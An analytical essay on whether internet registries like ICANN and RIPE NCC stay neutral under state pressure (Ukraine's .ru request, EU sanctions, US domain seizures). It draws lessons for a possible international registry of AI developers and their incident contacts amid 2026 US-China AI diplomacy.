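A court in Mauritius could hand AFRINIC to a receiver because AFRINIC is a Mauritian company. ICANN is a Californian company, and until 2016 the United States government had to authorise every change to the root zone. ICANN and the regional registries still claim to be neutral between states. That claim has held up better for the root zone than for individual domain names, and it would be much harder for a registry of AI models to make the same claim.

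### From American oversight to an advisory role

In 1998 the Clinton administration called for American control of the internet's names to end by 30 September 2000, but that control lasted sixteen years longer. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), Mueller describes ICANN's first twelve years as "a mess". ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure in 2002 and asked governments to rescue it.

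During those years ICANN kept the root zone's records under a contract with the US Commerce Department. Department officials checked that ICANN had followed its procedures for each change, then authorised Verisign to publish it. This was mostly routine, but the department could apply pressure informally. In August 2005 it asked ICANN to allow more time for objections to .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, after nearly 6,000 people wrote to complain. ICANN rejected .xxx in 2007 and approved it only in 2011, after an independent panel faulted the rejection.

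Other governments resented the United States' special position. At a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, they pointed out that it opposed government control of the internet while keeping control of ICANN. Six months later, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Mueller told Hendrix that this increased the pressure on the United States to give up control of ICANN, although the surveillance had nothing to do with the root zone.

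In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN first became more accountable. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents warned that Russia and China would gain control. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas denied their request on the last day of the contract, which then expired as planned.

Governments now take part in ICANN mainly through its advisory committee. ICANN's board needs 60% of its votes to reject the committee's consensus advice, and advice counts as consensus only if no government formally objects. The United States and China can therefore each block consensus advice that the other wants. This probably protects neutrality better than any declaration of neutrality would, because neither country has to trust ICANN's intentions. But ICANN stayed in California after the handover, so American courts and sanctions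 still apply to it.

### Ukraine's request

ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces the letter and the reply from Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive. Fedorov made three requests:

- revoke .ru, .su and Russia's Cyrillic ending, at least temporarily
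- help to revoke the security certificates of websites under those endings
- shut down four root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg

Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda websites had helped make the invasion's crimes possible, and that Russian cyberattacks were already making it harder for Ukrainians to communicate. Removing the endings, he said, would lead people to reliable information elsewhere. He also planned to ask RIPE NCC, the address registry whose region includes Russia, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

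Marby replied that ICANN changes a country's entry when authorised parties in that country ask, and that no agreed policy let it disconnect a domain ending on its own. He wrote that if one country could have another's ending removed, the damage to trust in the system would be "devastating and permanent". He added that people need broad access to the internet to get reliable information. Independent operators run the root servers, and other companies issue the certificates.

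He was right about the certificates, but his answer on the root servers was incomplete. The address in Fedorov's letter, 199.7.83.42, belongs to the root server that ICANN itself runs. ICANN could probably have withdrawn its machines in Russia, but resolvers there would have used copies elsewhere. Removing .ru was also technically possible, but ICANN had no policy that allowed it, so it refused by choice and not only for technical reasons.

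ICANN was probably right to leave .ru in place. Deleting it would have disabled the domain names of Russian hospitals and independent newspapers along with those of the state. Russia had also passed a law in 2019 to create a national domain name system, and deletion would have given its internet providers a strong reason to switch to it. Other governments would then have wondered whether their own domains might be next. Ukraine could fairly answer that leaving .ru in place also helped the Russian state, which kept using an entry that ICANN maintained. But a rule that let ICANN punish aggressors would have required it to identify the aggressor in every later war.

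RIPE NCC took the same position. According to an archived notice, its board resolved that war and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate, and promised to take "all lawful steps" to keep serving all members. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, accepted that the registry might look like an attractive source of leverage, and said this was why it had to stay neutral.

The resolution drew criticism. DatacenterDynamics' *Ukraine invasion brings Internet governance neutrality question into focus* reports objections to the political stance that company-led bodies imply by making such promises. On the registry's mailing list, Niels (2022), in *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*, objected that the registry was resisting governments' legal measures and justifying this with only an "underdeveloped" idea of neutrality. The word "lawful"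 also matters because RIPE NCC is a Dutch organisation and must obey European sanctions.

### Sanctions at RIPE NCC

When RIPE NCC finds that EU sanctions apply to a member, it freezes the member's registration. The member can't get more addresses or transfer the ones it has, but it keeps its registry entry and its contract and can still use its addresses. This lets RIPE NCC obey the law while the member's network stays online.

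By July 2026 the registry's screening had produced 2,172 alerts, according to RIPE NCC (2026). Staff had confirmed that sanctions applied in only 25 of these cases, about 1%. Most alerts are mistakes, but the law allows no grace period, so a flagged holder can't receive or transfer addresses until staff clear it. Another 16 holders were "on hold" because they had not cooperated or could not produce the right documents. The registry treats them as if they were under sanctions.

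Those 16 matter much more than their number suggests. The two groups together hold 4,833,536 IPv4 addresses, and adding up the registry's list gives 4,667,136 for the holders on hold. That is

4,667,136 ÷ 4,833,536 ≈ 97%

Two Iranian members account for most of it. Nearly all the restricted addresses therefore belong to holders not confirmed to be under sanctions. An AI registry that had to screen its applicants would face the same problem, and a small developer without the required documents could wait for years.

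A government can also make it hard for a registry to serve a member through the registry's banks, without giving the registry any order. RIPE NCC has no duty to follow American sanctions, but Dutch banks take them into account, which affects its ability to invoice members and receive payments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its bank temporarily stopped it from taking direct payments from members in Syria and Iran, according to an earlier RIPE NCC message to its community.

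Governments can also protect a registry from their own sanctions. Most people in RIPE NCC's community favoured a general exemption for internet numbers, according to CENTR's *How to protect the neutrality of address stewards in Europe* (2021), but only the EU could grant one. Some EU sanctions now include exemptions for internet resources, and RIPE NCC has a separate category for holders who benefit from these exemptions.

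### Seizing one name

American authorities regularly seize individual domain names. Prosecutors persuade a judge that a name is connected with a crime or a breach of sanctions, and the judge issues a warrant to the registry or the registrar. The company then points the name to a server the government controls, which usually shows visitors a seizure notice. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, and the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, are both in Virginia, so an American court can order the seizure of any name under those domains, even if the registrant and the registrar are abroad.

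In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 domain names used by an Iranian state broadcasting group, including presstv.com. In September 2024 it seized 32 names from a Russian influence campaign, some of which imitated newspapers such as *The Washington Post*. In March 2025 it seized garantex.org and two other names from Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange under American sanctions. Private companies can also use the courts, as Microsoft did in May 2025 when it obtained an order against about 2,300 names connected with Lumma, a program that steals passwords.

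Domain registries obey the courts of the country they are in, so they are not neutral when a government seizes a domain. Many American seizures protect people from fraud, and a judge has to approve them. But businesses all over the world use .com, and no Iranian or Russian court has the power over it that American courts have. Press TV moved to presstv.ir, whose registry is in Iran, where an American warrant has no effect.

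In a private lawsuit, American victims of terrorism asked a court to make ICANN hand over .ir, Iran's domain ending, because Iran had never paid the damages they had won from it. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in August 2016. It was willing to assume that a country's domain ending might be property, but found that seizing .ir would harm too many other people, including everyone with a .ir name.

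| Target | Who applied the pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Root zone | Ukraine, over .ru | ICANN refused |
| Root zone | Creditors of Iran, over .ir | An American court refused |
| Operator | The EU, through sanctions | RIPE NCC freezes records but leaves networks running |
| Operator | RIPE NCC's bank | Direct payments from two countries stopped for a time |
| One name | American courts | Registries hand over control |

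Neutrality held best at the root, where removing one entry hurts millions of bystanders and might lead a whole country to leave the system, and is weakest for single names, whose loss seldom hurts many other people. Nobody knows what would happen if the American government ordered ICANN to remove a rival country's ending, because none of these cases tested that. Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and the American government supported ICANN in the .ir case.

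Newer laws put more pressure on operators. Mueller's keynote lists a European cybersecurity law that covers registries and registrars, a US plan to require incident reports, from which ICANN sought an exemption, and the US communications regulator's attempt to claim authority over threats to the domain name system. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* adds the UN convention on cybercrime, whose rules on jurisdiction and access to data directly affect registries.

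### Mueller's case for keeping states out

Mueller thinks governments are a poor choice to run shared infrastructure because they often use technology as a weapon or for surveillance. He argues that if 193 states each made rules for the same global system, the rules would conflict and the system would split into national systems. A registry that belongs to no state can treat them all alike. His best evidence is ICANN's refusal to revoke Russia's top-level domains, and the EU and American laws he criticises show that democracies interfere too.

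Georgia Tech reports that he extends this preference for non-state bodies to AI. He told Hendrix that open models make national control less practical. People may not want DeepSeek's models in their country, but the models spread anyway because anyone can copy them.

But Mueller is much less hopeful about copying ICANN. In the 2024 keynote he said he laughs when international bodies call for "global governance of artificial intelligence", because AI has no central root zone and the groups involved want very different things. Domain names were also new, so governments, with one exception, had no existing authority over them to defend. He admitted to Hendrix that private institutions don't seem able to impose strict rules on AI either, and that he doesn't know what will. His work supports keeping states from controlling every shared record, but gives little support to the idea that a private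 registry could restrain AI.

### Coordinating and refusing

Mueller's keynote explains the difference by describing a globally consistent set of names as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. If China left the shared root while everyone else stayed, its companies would become harder to reach. Chinese and American officials can both want example.com to lead to the same place even if they distrust each other completely.

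A registry built to restrain AI has to refuse some applicants, or its approval means nothing. Refusing a Chinese model would bring American developers more customers and may give the American armed forces an advantage, while refusing an American model would benefit China. ICANN could stay out of the war in Ukraine by leaving its records unchanged. An AI registry would have no neutral default, because approving a dangerous model would also help some parties and hurt others.

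Suppose a country values the safety it gets from the registry at s. Each refusal of one of its own models costs it D, and each refusal of a rival's model gains it a fraction k of D. If it expects a refusals of its own models and b of its rival's, it does better to join only if

s > D × (a − k × b)

For a registry that only coordinates, a and b are both zero, so any benefit is enough to justify joining. In an invented example of a registry that restrains, D is $10 billion, k is 0.5 and each country expects two refusals on each side. Joining is then worthwhile for each country only if it values the added safety at more than $10 billion. If a suspicious government expects three refusals of its own models and only one of its rival's, that threshold rises to $25 billion. Both governments can have this suspicion about the same registry, although at most one of them can be right.

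Supporters of an AI registry can answer that a football referee sends players off and is still neutral, but that is because the teams agree on the rules before the match. Governments don't agree on what makes a model too dangerous, and even a rule worded the same for everyone can affect one side more. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would mainly hurt Chinese developers, who release most of the best open models, while limits on internal use would mainly hurt the American companies that have the strongest unreleased ones.

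Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former member of ICANN's board, argues in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that AI governance should borrow openness and broad participation from internet governance. But he says AI needs many more binding rules because it carries political risks and can act autonomously, whereas technicians could run the internet's registries from day to day without high risks. Those rules would make an AI registry's work less like the work that let ICANN stay neutral.

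### Where the powers stood in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a shared authority. They agreed in May to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents after a summit in Washington in September.

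The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments could therefore support "human control" without letting anyone inspect their AI systems.

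American officials have been clearer about what they oppose. In February the United States voted against appointing the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." At home the administration has relied partly on promises from companies. In September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves (Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026)).

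China supports the UN's work but has also created an alternative. In July, 29 countries, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa, signed the treaty for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. No Western state has joined, and the treaty gives no role to companies or civil society, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). An ICANN-style private registry would fit badly with this approach.

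On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global AI risk framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

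In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) say the UN's earlier internet summits succeeded partly because they did not try to write a global treaty. They also note persistent criticism that the summits produced few tangible results. A registry that can refuse applicants needs some source of authority, even though a forum can be useful without a treaty.

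Countries and companies that want to go further can do so without the United States and China. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised ways to shut models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the text lacks force. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a registry based on the Paris Call would start without two of the largest American developers and every developer in China.

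In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### What rivals might let a registry see

The US government would probably object little to a shared list of American developers and their contacts, since New York already publishes the developers' names. It would be far less willing to share test results or details of unreleased models with a body whose records Chinese officials could read. China could share the public filings of its AI services just as easily, but it would surely leave out military and internal models. The European Union could share more, because its law already requires developers to notify it about their largest models.

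China, the European Union and the United States all seem unlikely to let an outside body remove an entry from the registry. China decides for itself which AI services may be offered to its public. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal within the EU without a global registry. An American administration that rejects global governance would probably not let a global registry take an American product off the market.

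That leaves a registry of identities and incident contacts. Each entry would list a developer's legal name and home country, a contact who answers at any hour, and the responsible office in that country's government. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, the hospital's engineers or their government would know whom to call. The registry would accept every developer, so being listed would not give a rival an advantage. It could build on the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments have already agreed to create.

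Nuclear safety provides a good precedent. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. Members must name a point of contact and report civilian accidents that could affect other countries, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military systems, which would leave out some of the most dangerous AI systems.

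A phone number is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The registry could make regular test calls and publish who answered. This would embarrass a careless developer but might not persuade a government to answer in a crisis.

Rival states have sometimes agreed to share more than contact details. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave every covered long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, exchanged data twice a year and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Each could see much of the other's arsenal but had no power to delete the other's entries. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A registry limited to identity and contacts is therefore probably the most that the United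 States and China would accept now, but they might later agree to share more, most plausibly about things inspectors can count, such as chips.

Even the modest version would need protection from sanctions. If the host country made the registry freeze a Chinese developer's entry, the emergency number could go out of date, which would hurt the people trying to stop an incident more than the developer. The host would have to grant an exemption before the registry opened, so that sanctioned developers could always update their contacts.
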